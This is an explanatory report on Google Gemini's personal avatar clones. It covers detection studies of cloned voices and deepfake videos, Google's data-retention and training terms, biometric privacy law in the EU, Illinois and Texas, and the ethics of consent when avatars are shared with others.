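Engineers train face-recognition networks to give the same answer whether someone is smiling, frowning or badly lit. This is useful for unlocking a phone, but it means the likeness score can fail to reflect differences a friend would notice. If Farah smiles with one side of her mouth and her avatar smiles evenly, the avatar might still score very well, even though her sister would probably see the difference at once.

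The score also captures little about movement. Dahan and colleagues calculate it from five frames of each clip, so a strange expression between those frames doesn't affect it. In their test with new celebrity footage, a system that combined an ElevenLabs voice with video from a separate model had the best face similarity (0.894) but the worst lip-sync error (11.86).

Average similarity can also hide swapped voices in clips with two people. Chen and colleagues warn that it can stay high because both faces and both voices may still be excellent copies, so they also count how often each face and voice goes to the right person. Such swaps could matter for Gemini now that users can share avatars with friends.

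People are unusual judges of their own clones because they know their face mostly from mirrors, which reverse it, and hear their voice partly through the bones of their skull. Many dislike ordinary recordings of themselves for this reason. So someone who says a clone doesn't sound like them may just dislike how they sound in any recording, and a friend might think the clone was perfect. But they may also notice real errors that a stranger can't, such as a phrase stressed in a way they never would.

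### What reviewers found

Payne tried the feature on 20 May, asking for a video of the avatar in front of a penthouse view of Chicago, explaining how easy it is to make one. The 10-second clip took a few minutes to generate. Payne thought the lip movements and small facial expressions were "shockingly good" and was most impressed to hear "my own specific vocal inflections". Payne said the result wasn't perfect, but didn't say what was wrong with it.

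The first tester at Android Authority found the face and tone of voice realistic enough to fool most acquaintances, but could tell it was AI and called it "a very polished digital clone". Maring's campus clip got a similar verdict a day later, and Android Authority reports that its voice also sounded like Maring's.

Lifehacker's tester found the voice right but monotone. In a product review made with the avatar, the video also showed the wrong phone model.

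The phone is wrong because an avatar is a reference only for the person. Adding a photo of the right phone would probably help.

It is harder to explain why Payne heard familiar inflections and Lifehacker's tester heard a monotone. Payne may have read more expressive phrases, or the two prompts may have led to different deliveries. Payne's normal way of speaking may also be closer to the model's default, but one clip from each person isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

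All of these testers knew that the clip was fake and were judging a copy of themselves. Their predictions about mothers and acquaintances are plausible, but none of them reports showing the clips to either group. Gadget reviewers may also be easier or harder to impress than other people. Controlled studies avoid most of these problems, although they used other companies' clones.

### Whether listeners can tell a cloned voice

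Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, using only two short recordings of each, and tested the clones on 604 people.

About half of the listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical (median) listener said "same" every time. This fell to 83% of the time when one clip was a clone, and to 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. So the clones captured most, but not all, of what listeners used to recognise a voice.

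The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that people were even worse at telling clones from real voices. They also used ElevenLabs, cloning 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each, and played the clones and real recordings of the same speakers to 50 British listeners. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a second experiment with 50 listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%.

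The difference between the studies may come from how the researchers prepared the clips. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real voices and the clones, and regenerated clones with obvious faults. Barrington and colleagues left more of these clues in. Lavan and colleagues also had more speech to clone from. Their test is closer to what a careful user would get by discarding bad clips, while Barrington and colleagues' test is closer to what someone would get by keeping the first result.

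Both studies suggest that Gemini's avatars have an advantage in passing as real. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted clips and 56.7% for scripted ones. An avatar speaks for 10 or 15 seconds at most, often from a script. The participants also knew they were looking for fakes, whereas someone scrolling through videos usually isn't.

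But ElevenLabs specializes in voices, while Omni has to produce a voice along with everything else in the clip. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, so neither study measures how good the best clones are now.

### Whether viewers can tell a fake video

The extra detail in video seems to help people spot fakes less than one might expect. In *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, each judged sets of 30 videos, half of them fake. They could watch each video up to 10 times. They spotted 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections, but only 52.6% in the new one.

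The volunteers did better than chance at telling fake videos from real ones in the new collection. They called 52.6% of the fakes fake, but only 24% of the real videos. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the two figures would have been about the same. The study, subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is therefore too pessimistic when it describes 52.6% as barely above chance.

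Averaging the accuracy on real and fake clips makes the studies easier to compare:

| Study | Real clips judged real | Fakes judged real | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues (voices) | 67.4% | 39.2% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones (voices) | 62% | 58% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second experiment (voices) | 72% | 70% | 51% |
| *DF26*, new collection (video) | 76.0% | 47.4% | 64% |

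By this measure, Lavan and colleagues' listeners were almost guessing, while the viewers in *DF26* were wrong about one clip in three.

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, report a similar figure of 60% for 87 people who watched real and generated videos. Their clips showed historical footage, film scenes and nature, so the study provides little evidence about clones of a particular person. It is more useful for showing that viewers tended to assume videos were AI-generated, and often mistook real footage of natural environments for generated video.

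Good voice clones also seem to make people doubt real recordings. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the fakes were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were clones.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that people don't have a single skill for spotting both, so the results for faces and voices shouldn't be combined into one prediction for avatars. Someone who is good at noticing a strange mouth may miss a strange voice, although a clip with both gives them two chances to notice something wrong.

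### Friends, relatives and live conversation

Most of these participants were judging strangers. People usually send avatar videos to others who know them, so it matters whether familiarity helps.

Knowing a famous person's face may not help people spot a fake still picture. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, researchers used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E to make red-carpet-style pictures of real people the participants knew. The participants couldn't distinguish them from genuine photographs. The result may not apply to videos of family members, because video adds voice and movement, and most people know their family better than they know celebrities.

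There is some evidence in the other direction. Barrington and colleagues cite a large 2024 study of fabricated political speeches in which people were right at least 80% of the time, and note that most listeners already know how politicians sound. The fakes in that study are old, so the figure might be lower today. Strangers have no original to compare a clone with, but Lavan and colleagues note that when people know the voice, or it is their own, how favourably they rate the clone depends on how similar it sounds to the original.

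Clones are easier to spot in conversation. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked live with AI-driven avatars, including ones from HeyGen and Tavus. Afterwards, 80.5% reported realising within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% reported never realising. Common clues included the tone of voice, a too-perfect appearance, poor lip-syncing and slow replies. The reported times may be too short, because people estimated them from memory, in answer to a question that made clear they had been talking to an AI.

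A Gemini avatar video gives its viewers no such opportunity. It doesn't respond to them, so they can't notice a late reply, and the user can discard any clip in which the lips look wrong. If a relative doubts a video, phoning the person it shows and asking about it is probably more reliable than watching it again.

The most relevant test would show strangers, colleagues and close family a mix of real and generated clips of Gemini users, but nobody appears to have published one. Existing studies suggest that a short clip would fool many strangers, but it remains very uncertain how often one would fool people who know the user well.

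## The recordings as biometric data

Google has to store something from the enrolment session to keep an avatar usable. It may hold the raw recording, data derived from it, and the finished videos, each under different rules.

### What Google keeps, and for how long

| | Raw recording | Derived data | Finished videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where Google keeps it** | The Google Account (for Gemini and Flow) or the YouTube channel | Not stated | The user's Gemini or YouTube activity, and wherever they publish |
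| **How long** | Until the user deletes it or three years pass without use | Not stated | 18 months by default in the activity log; published copies stay up |
| **Who may see it** | Human reviewers; the owner gets a preview | Human reviewers | The owner, human reviewers and any audience |
| **How to delete it** | In the Google Account or the YouTube app | Not stated | Separately, in each service |

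The owner of a raw recording can check when they made it and which services have used the avatar. They may not be able to replay the recording, because Google describes the preview as a sample image. People who receive a shared avatar can't open, edit or delete the recording behind it.

For Gemini and Flow, the three years start when the owner last used or accessed the recording. Google doesn't say whether looking at the preview counts. Google's *Your data and using AI features on YouTube* gives the same rule for the separate YouTube copy, but YouTube says on its avatar help page that only making new content counts.

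Derived data is the least clear of the three. The published systems described earlier turn a face and voice into lists of numbers, and Google may well store something similar, but it describes this data only as "data derived and generated from your recordings". When a user deletes a recording, Google removes the "recorded selfie and voice data" from its systems, but it doesn't say whether it also removes the derived data.

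Finished videos follow the general rules for Gemini chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), users can change the 18-month retention period to three months, 36 months or no limit. If they turn off "Keep activity", Google normally keeps new chats for 72 hours. But human reviewers read some chats, and Google disconnects those from the account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

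Suppose Gina has recorded avatars for both Gemini and YouTube, has published a Short with one of them, and now wants to remove everything. She has to delete one recording in her Google Account and the other in the YouTube app. Neither step removes the Short. She can turn off video remixing for it, which also deletes other people's video remixes, and then delete the Short. She also has to clear her Gemini and YouTube activity, and YouTube may keep what she deletes there for another 30 days. Even then, Google could still have a reviewer's copy of a chat, and a stranger could have a downloaded video.

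### What Google promises about the recordings

Google makes four commitments about avatar data:

- It doesn't use the recordings to identify the user or anyone else.
- It won't sell the recordings to any third party.
- It won't share the user's data with third parties, except as its privacy policy or, for Cloud customers, its data processing terms permit.
- It doesn't use the recordings to train the generative AI models behind its services, "except to address abuse or harm".

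The first, second and fourth commitments cover only "your recordings", which Google defines as the recordings of the user's face and voice, and the same sentence mentions derived data separately. Read literally, the fourth commitment would let Google train a model on the numbers it had extracted from a face, but not on the footage itself. This may just be loose drafting, and Google could easily fix it by adding derived data to that commitment.

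The training promise doesn't cover finished videos either. With Keep activity on, Google uses saved chats, including what Gemini generates, to improve its services and train generative models. Its privacy notice makes no exception for videos of an avatar. So Google could promise not to train on Gina's recording and still train on a video that shows her face and copies her voice. Gina could prevent this by turning off Keep activity before making the video, unless she then sent Google feedback on it.

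Google might need the exception for "abuse or harm" if, for example, people were getting Omni to put avatars in sexual videos and Google needed examples to teach the model to refuse. But Google doesn't define abuse or harm, or limit the exception to recordings involved in a suspected case. Training a model on a million ordinary recordings to tell real faces from fake ones would also address abuse, even though the people recorded had done nothing wrong.

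Google might not need the exception for that. A deepfake detector that only labels videos as real or fake isn't a generative model, so the promise doesn't apply to it. Google separately reserves the right to use the recordings and derived data to improve safety and security across its services, "including AI safety". If Google trained a model on someone's recording, deleting the recording later wouldn't remove its influence on the model.

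Human reviewers help with this safety work, which may include the liveness check. Google doesn't say how many recordings they see, whether they work for Google or a contractor, or whether they can see whose account a recording comes from. Google unlinks ordinary chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Doing the same for recordings would protect people less, because a reviewer who knows someone could recognise their face or voice without seeing their account details.

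### How three laws define biometric data

Companies that hold biometric data often have extra legal duties, but the definition of biometric data varies by law. The table compares the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as explained in Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) and the biometric chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*.

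| | GDPR | Illinois (BIPA) | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural features that allows or confirms unique identification | Fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry; also information based on these and "used to identify an individual" | Fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and records of hand or face geometry |
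| **Photographs** | Only after technical processing that allows identification | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| **Permission** | A general ban with narrow exceptions, if the purpose is unique identification | Written notice and a written release, which can be electronic | Notice and consent |
| **Deletion** | No fixed period | When the purpose is satisfied, or within three years of the last interaction if that is sooner | Within a year after the purpose expires |
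| **Who can sue** | Regulators can act and individuals can sue | Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation | The state attorney general |

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as data that makes it possible to uniquely identify a person. Article 9 puts stricter rules on biometric data processed for that purpose. A company could therefore hold biometric data without having to meet the conditions of Article 9, though the GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data would still apply.

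Raw footage generally doesn't meet the first test. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that a digital photograph may show someone's physical features without being biometric data, and that producing biometric data from it takes further technical steps. Kindt reaches the same conclusion about stored voice recordings in a chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Regulating Biometrics* (2023).

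### Does it matter that Google doesn't identify anyone?

Google's first commitment suggests a simple argument that avatar recordings aren't biometric data. It has two premises:

1. Data about a face or voice is biometric only if someone uses it to identify a person.
2. Google doesn't use avatar recordings to identify anyone.

The second premise is plausible, because Google can check that a live person is in front of the camera without identifying them. But outsiders have only Google's assurance that the premise is true, and that assurance covers the recordings but not the data derived from them.

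The first premise depends on the law.

**Under the GDPR**, the premise is wrong for Article 4(14), which covers data that *allows* identification. A list of numbers that captures Gina's face well enough to redraw it could probably also be used to pick her out of a crowd, in which case it would be biometric data even if Google never used it that way. The premise is close to right for Article 9. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, treats a technically processed fingerprint as a special category of data if it is used to identify or authenticate someone. If Google's second premise is true, the strict rules of Article 9 probably wouldn't apply.

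**In Illinois**, companies have argued the first premise in court with little success. When a user sued YouTube over Face Blur, a tool that finds the faces in a video so that the uploader can hide them, YouTube argued that a biometric identifier must identify a person. In 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case (*Colombo v. YouTube, LLC*, reproduced on FindLaw). The judge reasoned that the legislature had defined "biometric identifier" as a list that includes scans of face geometry, and that courts had to follow that definition even if it differed from the everyday meaning.

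A year later, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a position between the two in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). It held that a face scan counts only if it *can* identify someone, but cited with approval an earlier ruling that a company doesn't have to use it that way. So the first premise fails in Illinois too, and Google would need to show that its data couldn't identify anyone.

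Meta did show this. Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook had turned his face into a string of numbers called a "face signature" to check whether it matched any of the uploader's friends. Meta presented evidence that nobody could work back from the numbers to a person, and that the numbers existed for only a fraction of a second. The court found that Zellmer had offered nothing to contradict this evidence.

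That defence is much less likely to work for an avatar. As long as the user wants the avatar, Google has to keep enough data to reproduce a recognisable face, and it keeps the recording in an account that usually has the user's name on it.

In a case about Meta's face filters, a judge rejected a similar defence at an early stage because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that account setup linked names to face scans, the law firm Nelson Mullins reports. In June 2026 the same judge let a class action over Apple's Photos app proceed. According to Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, one question in that case is whether Apple can identify users by combining their "faceprints" with the names and email addresses it already has. If so, it will be harder to argue that avatar data can't identify anyone. Neither ruling decided whether the company had broken the law.

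Google has a better argument about the raw recording. BIPA excludes photographs, and footage of a face isn't obviously a "scan of face geometry" until software measures it. But when Google Photos users sued over face templates, Google argued that only in-person scans counted, not measurements taken from photographs, Courthouse News reported. People who record an avatar are there in person, so if Google measures their faces during enrolment, its earlier argument would support counting those measurements as scans.

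**In Texas**, the definition mentions neither identification nor photographs, so the first premise fails there as well. But since 1 January 2026, the law has exempted the processing or storage of biometric identifiers involved in offering an AI system, unless someone uses the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. This exemption appears to cover avatars. Google's commitment may therefore be enough to keep the Texas law from applying, even if the data Google holds is still a "biometric identifier".

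Google acknowledges that some face and voice data, and data derived from it, "may be considered biometric data in certain jurisdictions". It doesn't name the jurisdictions or say which data it means, and it doesn't make the two-premise argument about avatars itself. Google isn't admitting that any particular law applies, but it clearly doesn't assume that its promise not to identify people settles whether the data is biometric everywhere.

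### Earlier cases over faces and voices

Google has already paid to settle several claims about biometric data, though none of them involved avatars.

The best-known case concerns Google Photos, which groups pictures of the same face. Fortune (2019) reported that a federal judge found that Google had scanned faces without permission, but ruled in its favour because the people affected hadn't suffered any harm. Google later agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims over the same tool. IAPP's *Google’s $100M BIPA settlement approved and other updates* put the expected payment at $200 to $400 for each eligible Illinois resident.

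Google agreed to pay $8.75 million in a second Illinois settlement, which appears to be the one the National Law Review describes without naming the company. That case was about face and voice models of roughly 660,000 students who used an education platform. Divided equally among them, before legal fees, the money would come to about $13 each.

The Face Blur case ended in a settlement of just over $6 million, to which a judge gave final approval in January 2026. Legal Reader notes that YouTube didn't admit wrongdoing and maintained that the tool couldn't recognise anyone.

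The largest payment went to Texas. The Texas Attorney General announced in May 2025 that Google would pay $1.375 billion, and the parties finalised the deal on 31 October. The settlement resolved biometric claims involving Google Photos and Google Assistant, along with claims about location tracking and private browsing, and the announcement didn't give separate amounts for each. The Washington Examiner's *Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims* quotes Google calling them "old claims" and reports that the company didn't have to change any products. The Texas exemption for AI took effect two months after the deal was final.

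Nobody appears to have sued over Gemini's Avatar feature so far. The closest case is about photo editing in Gemini. According to Cities 92.9, John Adams, an Illinois resident, uploaded a close-up of his face in late 2025 and asked Gemini for a professional profile picture with a suit and tidier hair. He alleges that Gemini scanned his face to do this and that Google never got his written consent. Users of Lensa, a photo app, made similar claims about its "magic avatars" in 2023.

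A win for Adams would show that BIPA can apply when someone asks an AI system to alter their own picture, even if nobody tries to identify them. Avatar users' position is slightly different because they tap "I agree" before recording.

Google also faces a claim about voices. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026) reports that a group of journalists, podcasters and voice actors sued the company in May under BIPA and other Illinois laws.

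### What a violation could cost in Illinois

BIPA allows a company to collect a person's biometric identifier if it first tells them in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose, and for how long, and gets a written release. An electronic signature is enough, so tapping "I agree" could count if the screen includes all of this information. A court might not accept a notice that users' data "may be considered biometric" in some places, because this is vaguer than telling them that Google is collecting a biometric identifier.

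The person who signs the release must also be the person being recorded. Suppose Hal taps "I agree" in his own account and then points the phone at Ivan, who reads the numbers. Google now has a recording of Ivan's face but a release only from Hal. Ivan could have a claim even if he has never had a Google account, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Zellmer* that the Act protects people who aren't customers.

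Suppose a court found that Google had collected biometric identifiers from 100,000 people in Illinois without a valid release (an invented figure, since Google hasn't published how many people there have avatars). The Act sets damages of at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one:

- **Negligent:** 100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million
- **Intentional or reckless:** 100,000 × $5,000 = $500 million

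Until 2024, the total could have been far higher, because the Illinois Supreme Court had ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that a company broke the law each time it collected the same person's data. If each of the 100,000 people had pressed "Retake" twice, Google would have made 300,000 recordings, and the total for negligent violations would have been $300 million.

In August 2024 the state changed the law so that a person can recover only once if a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. Retakes would no longer add to the total, which would return to $100 million. The outcome is less clear for someone who recorded once for Gemini and again for YouTube, but a court would probably treat the two procedures as the same method because they are nearly identical.

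In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to cases that were already pending in 2024, according to ISBA's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The ruling helps companies facing those older cases. The new rule would apply to avatars anyway, because they came out after the change.

These totals are most useful as an upper range for negotiations. The Google Photos settlement offered people well under $1,000 each, and the student settlement far less.

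### The missing explanation for Europe

Google hasn't said why it excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from avatars. Its Gemini help page and its announcement of avatars in Vids (Google, 2026) both list the exclusion without explanation.

The GDPR may be the reason for these exclusions. But a strict biometric law doesn't always keep the feature out, since Illinois has one and Google doesn't list it among the excluded places. Google also withholds features that don't involve copying faces from the same regions. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) reports that Gemini Spark, which runs errands on the web for its user, is unavailable in all three, and that Google gave no reason for that either.

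## Agreeing to be cloned, and letting others use the clone

Tapping "I agree" might count as a written release in Illinois, but it's still unclear whether the person has consented to everything later done with their face and voice, especially now that Google lets people share their avatars.

### What makes consent valid

To consent is to permit something that would otherwise wrong you. A surgeon who operates with your consent is treating you, and one who operates without it is usually assaulting you. Philosophers and lawyers commonly require consent to be:

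- **Free.** The person could have said no. The recitals of the GDPR, which explain how to read it, add that people don't consent freely if refusing or withdrawing would cost them something.
- **Informed.** The person understands what they are permitting. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), ask for a substantial understanding rather than a complete one, which few patients could manage.
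- **Specific.** The permission covers a particular act or purpose. Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that people agree to things under a description, so they may not have agreed to everything that follows from them.
- **Revocable.** The person can change their mind. Article 7 of the GDPR says withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, but a withdrawal doesn't make what the company did earlier unlawful.

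Google doesn't offer avatars in the EU, so the GDPR is useful here only as a clear statement of the standard.

People disagree most about the condition that consent be revocable. Someone can validly consent to a tattoo even though the tattooist can't undo it, so the condition can only sensibly mean that people can stop what hasn't happened yet. This is hard to apply to videos because a friend may have made one last year, but new people can keep watching it.

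### Recording yourself, making a video, and letting a friend make one

Suppose Jane records an avatar. She permits Google to copy her face and voice, but so far she has permitted nothing to anyone else.

When Jane makes a video of herself, she can't know in advance exactly what the model will generate. But she sees the clip before anyone else does and can delete it, so by the time she posts it, her consent is about as specific and informed as consent can be.

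If Jane lets her friend Karl use her avatar, she agrees to videos that neither of them has thought of yet. Karl writes the prompts, watches the results and decides which to keep. Jane can base her decision only on what she knows about Karl. Many people would happily record an avatar for their own use but never agree to let someone else use it.

### Sora's cameos

OpenAI let people share AI clones of themselves before Google did. Its Sora app, launched in September 2025, was a social network for AI-generated videos. Users recorded their face and voice to make a "cameo", then chose who could use it: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone. They could see and remove any video that included their cameo, even a draft that its maker hadn't posted.

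Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let everyone use his cameo, and users promptly made fake security footage of him stealing graphics cards from a shop. The original settings controlled only who could use a cameo. Others wanted more control, and within days OpenAI let people add written restrictions on how their cameos could be used, such as a ban on political commentary.

According to *Google Makes It Easy to Deepfake Yourself*, OpenAI wound the app down after less than seven months. Video is expensive to generate, and costs and OpenAI's other priorities probably had more to do with this than cameos did, so the closure is weak evidence that people don't want to share their likeness.

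Google started more cautiously, by letting people use only their own avatars. This keeps consent simple, since the person in the video is also the person who asked for it. It also rules out group videos, unless people upload pictures of their friends. Sharing an avatar requires its owner to act, whereas a user can upload a friend's photo without asking, although Google's privacy notice tells users to get permission before using other people's faces or voices in Gemini.

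### How sharing works in Gemini

The owner-only rule still applied on 8 July, when Android Authority's *Gemini could make avatars even better* (2026) reported on unfinished text in Google's Android app. According to the text, any "ginger" that someone shared with the user would appear there. "Ginger" was apparently a placeholder for "avatar". Android Authority wondered what limits Google would put on recipients.

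In the version that Google released in October, owners can invite someone to use their clone by entering that person's Gmail address, and can set a date on which access ends. The recipient has to accept the invitation. Priyadarshini reports that friends can then tag each other in prompts and make images and videos of the whole group.

Google advises people to share their avatar only with those they trust, because "you will not have control over what they generate using your avatar". It also says recipients can make content with the owner's "likeness and/or voice", which suggests that a recipient could use the voice without the face.

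The owner can revoke access at any time, which stops the recipient from making anything new, but Google doesn't delete what the recipient has already made. Deleting the recordings, covered earlier, also leaves finished videos in place.

A clip that Karl makes is presumably part of his Gemini chats, so his settings would decide how long Google keeps it and whether Google can train on it. If Jane has turned off "Keep activity" to stop Google training on videos of her, her setting wouldn't apply to Karl's clips.

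Permission is also more complicated when a clip shows more than one person. Suppose Jane and Leo have never met, but each has shared an avatar with Karl. Karl could make a clip of them kissing. Each trusted Karl with their own likeness, but neither agreed to appear with the other, and neither could have asked who else's avatar Karl had.

### What other services tell the owner

Some companies that sell avatars for business videos tell owners much more about how others use their avatars. Vyond's *Consent and Sharing Permissions for Custom AI Avatars* (2025) explains that owners get an email when someone they've shared their avatar with makes a video with it, and that they can find out who made the video and watch it. Vidyard's *How to share your avatar with your teammates* describes similar notices, which owners can turn off.

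| Service | Who can receive an avatar | What the owner learns about each video | What happens to existing videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | Google users the owner invites | Google's privacy notice mentions no alert | They stay when access ends |
| **Sora (closed)** | Approved people, mutual followers or everyone | The owner could view it, even as a draft | The owner could remove them |
| **Vyond** | People on the same subscription | An email, the maker's name and the video | Not stated |
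| **Vidyard** | People or whole teams on the same company account | An email and an in-app notice with a link | They stay when access ends |

Colleagues making sales videos get closer supervision than friends making jokes, which is odd, though there is a case for it. An office may make a few videos a week, whereas a group of friends might make dozens in an evening and discard most of them. Friends may also not want each other to see every failed attempt. Still, Vidyard sends notices unless the owner turns them off, which seems better than sending none.

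None of these notices gives the owner a veto. By the time the email from Vyond or Vidyard arrives, the video exists.

### The argument that the owner chose it

The obvious defence of sharing is that nobody has to do it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The owner is an adult who freely chose to share the avatar.
2. The owner knew what sharing allows, because Google warned them.
3. By sharing, the owner permitted every lawful video that the recipient might make.
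4. Someone who freely and knowingly permits an act isn't wronged by it.
5. So no lawful video that the recipient makes wrongs the owner.

The conclusion covers only the owner. A clip could still deceive its viewers or embarrass someone else in it.

The weak point is the claim that sharing permits every lawful video. Google's warning shows that Jane knew Karl *might* make something she would hate, but knowing about a risk is different from permitting what might happen. Someone who lends a friend a car knows the friend might drive it badly, and can still reasonably be angry if they do.

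If Jane complains that nobody told her, Google can defend itself fairly well by pointing to the warning, but Karl can't.

Suppose Jane shares her avatar with her partner, Karl, and he has 40 clips of her by the time they break up. Jane revokes his access, which stops him from making new clips, but he keeps the 40. A year later, he could post an affectionate one so that it looks as though they are back together. Jane was happy with that clip when he made it, but she never agreed to this use of it.

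Most people accept that an ex-partner also keeps ordinary photos, but those record things that happened, and their number is fixed once the couple stop seeing each other. With an avatar, Karl can keep making new scenes until Jane remembers to revoke it. If he sees the break-up coming, he can make clips in advance. If each took four minutes to make, he could make 45 in three hours, provided his plan's limits allowed it.

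Karl could also use a clip, which contains Jane's face and voice, to clone her in another company's tool without her consent. Revoking access to her Google avatar wouldn't affect that clone. He could do the same with an old holiday video, though, so sharing an avatar may not add much of this risk for people whose friends already have a lot of footage of them.

**A humiliating but lawful clip**

Leo shares his avatar with Maya so she can make a birthday video. She makes one of him sobbing and begging his former girlfriend to take him back, and sends it to their football team. There is no nudity or fraud, and everyone knows the clip is AI-generated.

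Leo was free to refuse and had read the warning, but he still seems to have a complaint against Maya, so sharing probably doesn't permit every lawful video. O'Neill's point about descriptions applies here. Leo agreed to "let Maya make a birthday video", and although the same tap on the screen also made the sobbing video possible, he didn't agree to that. Gemini gives him no way to record the difference, because its access settings cover only people and dates.

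Some friends do let each other use their clones however they like, and enjoy the results. The argument would be much stronger if Leo had told Maya she could make anything she liked, however unflattering. But the same setting has to work for those friends and for Leo and Maya.

Nina's manager asks everyone on the team to record an avatar for the company's training videos. She would rather not, but her performance review is next month.

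Nina's case casts doubt on the claim that the owner chose freely. Nobody has threatened her, but she may never learn whether refusing would have hurt her. For this reason, the European Data Protection Board, which advises on how to apply the GDPR, thinks employees' consent is unlikely to be free in most cases. That seems too strong for a volunteer who likes being on camera, but it fits Nina's case well.

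Google's settings don't help Nina much. Her employer's administrator can turn the feature off in Vids, but she can only choose whether to record. People may enrol only themselves, but that rule doesn't stop a manager from asking her to enrol or giving her a script for her avatar to read.

A real alternative to being cloned would help. Vids has stock presenters who can read the same script, so a company could let people decline without giving a reason and lose very little. For those who accept, it could also agree in writing which videos it will make and when it will retire them, since the videos may otherwise stay in use years after the employee has left.

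Since 2025, a contract term in California can be unenforceable if it lets a digital replica of someone do work they would otherwise have done in person without describing the intended uses in reasonable detail. But the rule protects only people who had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them, and a casual request from a manager may not involve a contract term at all.

Omar shared his avatar with his sister Paula without setting an end date, and then died. He can no longer revoke her access, and Google doesn't say in its notice that his death ends it.

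The three-year limit on unused recordings might end Paula's access, unless her videos count as use. Google can also delete a personal account after two years of inactivity, and relatives can ask Google to close a dead person's account. So her access will probably end eventually, but perhaps long after Omar would have wanted it to.

Omar might equally have wanted access to continue. A dying parent could record an avatar so that the family can make birthday messages with it, though agreeing to that isn't agreeing to have the avatar give a speech at the parent's funeral. Google could ask owners, when they share, whether access should continue after they die. If they don't answer, ending access seems the better default, because the family can do without new clips and Omar can't object to them.

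### Delegation, trust and the rules on misuse

Defenders of sharing have some good replies to these cases.

Adults may delegate. People let lawyers sign for them and press officers speak for them, often without checking every word. Vidyard recommends sharing an avatar so that a teammate can take over someone's video work. Adults can already let others run their bank accounts, so it would be patronising to stop them from sharing their avatars.

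But a person who acts for someone else usually has duties. Under US agency law, an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the person they represent and stay within the authority they were given. That authority ends once the agent learns that the person has died. Maya took on no such duties by accepting Leo's avatar. The reply therefore works well for an assistant who makes a manager's weekly update, but badly for a friend who may use the avatar however they like.

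People often trust friends with their house keys, and most of those friends don't steal from them. Most shared avatars will probably be used for harmless things like silly birthday videos. Someone who shares an avatar with one sibling takes a much smaller risk than a Sora user who opened a cameo to everyone.

This seems right but incomplete, because trust between friends relies partly on finding out when it has been abused. You notice if the television has gone, but Leo may never learn about a clip in someone else's group chat, and if he doesn't, he can't decide to trust Maya less.

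Google's terms and its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy still apply, including to recipients. The policy bans harassment and bullying, so Maya's clip might well violate it.

The difficulty is again that someone has to notice the misuse. Gemini could refuse an obviously abusive prompt, but a man crying about a break-up is also an ordinary scene. Whether it is bullying depends on Leo, Maya and the football team, and the software has almost no information about them. A clip can also be unwelcome without breaking any rule, as with Karl's affectionate video of Jane.

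### Which safeguards would help

Google could ask the owner to approve each video, tell the owner about each use, or let the owner recall videos that already exist. These would help in different cases:

| | Approval of each video | Notice of each use | Recall of existing videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The separated couple** | Karl has only clips that Jane once liked | Jane knows which clips exist | Removes clips from Google's services, but not downloaded copies |
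| **The humiliating clip** | Leo can stop it before the team sees it | Leo can confront Maya and revoke access | Removes it, perhaps after the team has watched it |
| **The employee** | Little help if Nina can't safely refuse | Little help, since she knows about the videos | Could help after she leaves, if the company can't block it |
| **The owner who dies** | New videos stop, as nobody can approve them | No help | Helps only if an heir can use it |

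Approval makes consent most specific, because the owner agrees to an actual video, but it is also the most tedious option. Suppose Karl makes clips with three friends, and each independently approves 90% of them. All three would approve only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of his clips, and he would have to wait for the slowest friend every time. Google could reduce the burden by asking for approval only when a recipient wants to download or share a clip, though a recipient could still film the screen.

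With recall, Jane could delete any clip that includes her, even one that also shows three friends who want to keep it. Blurring her face and replacing her voice instead might be a fair compromise, but it wouldn't change copies outside Google's services.

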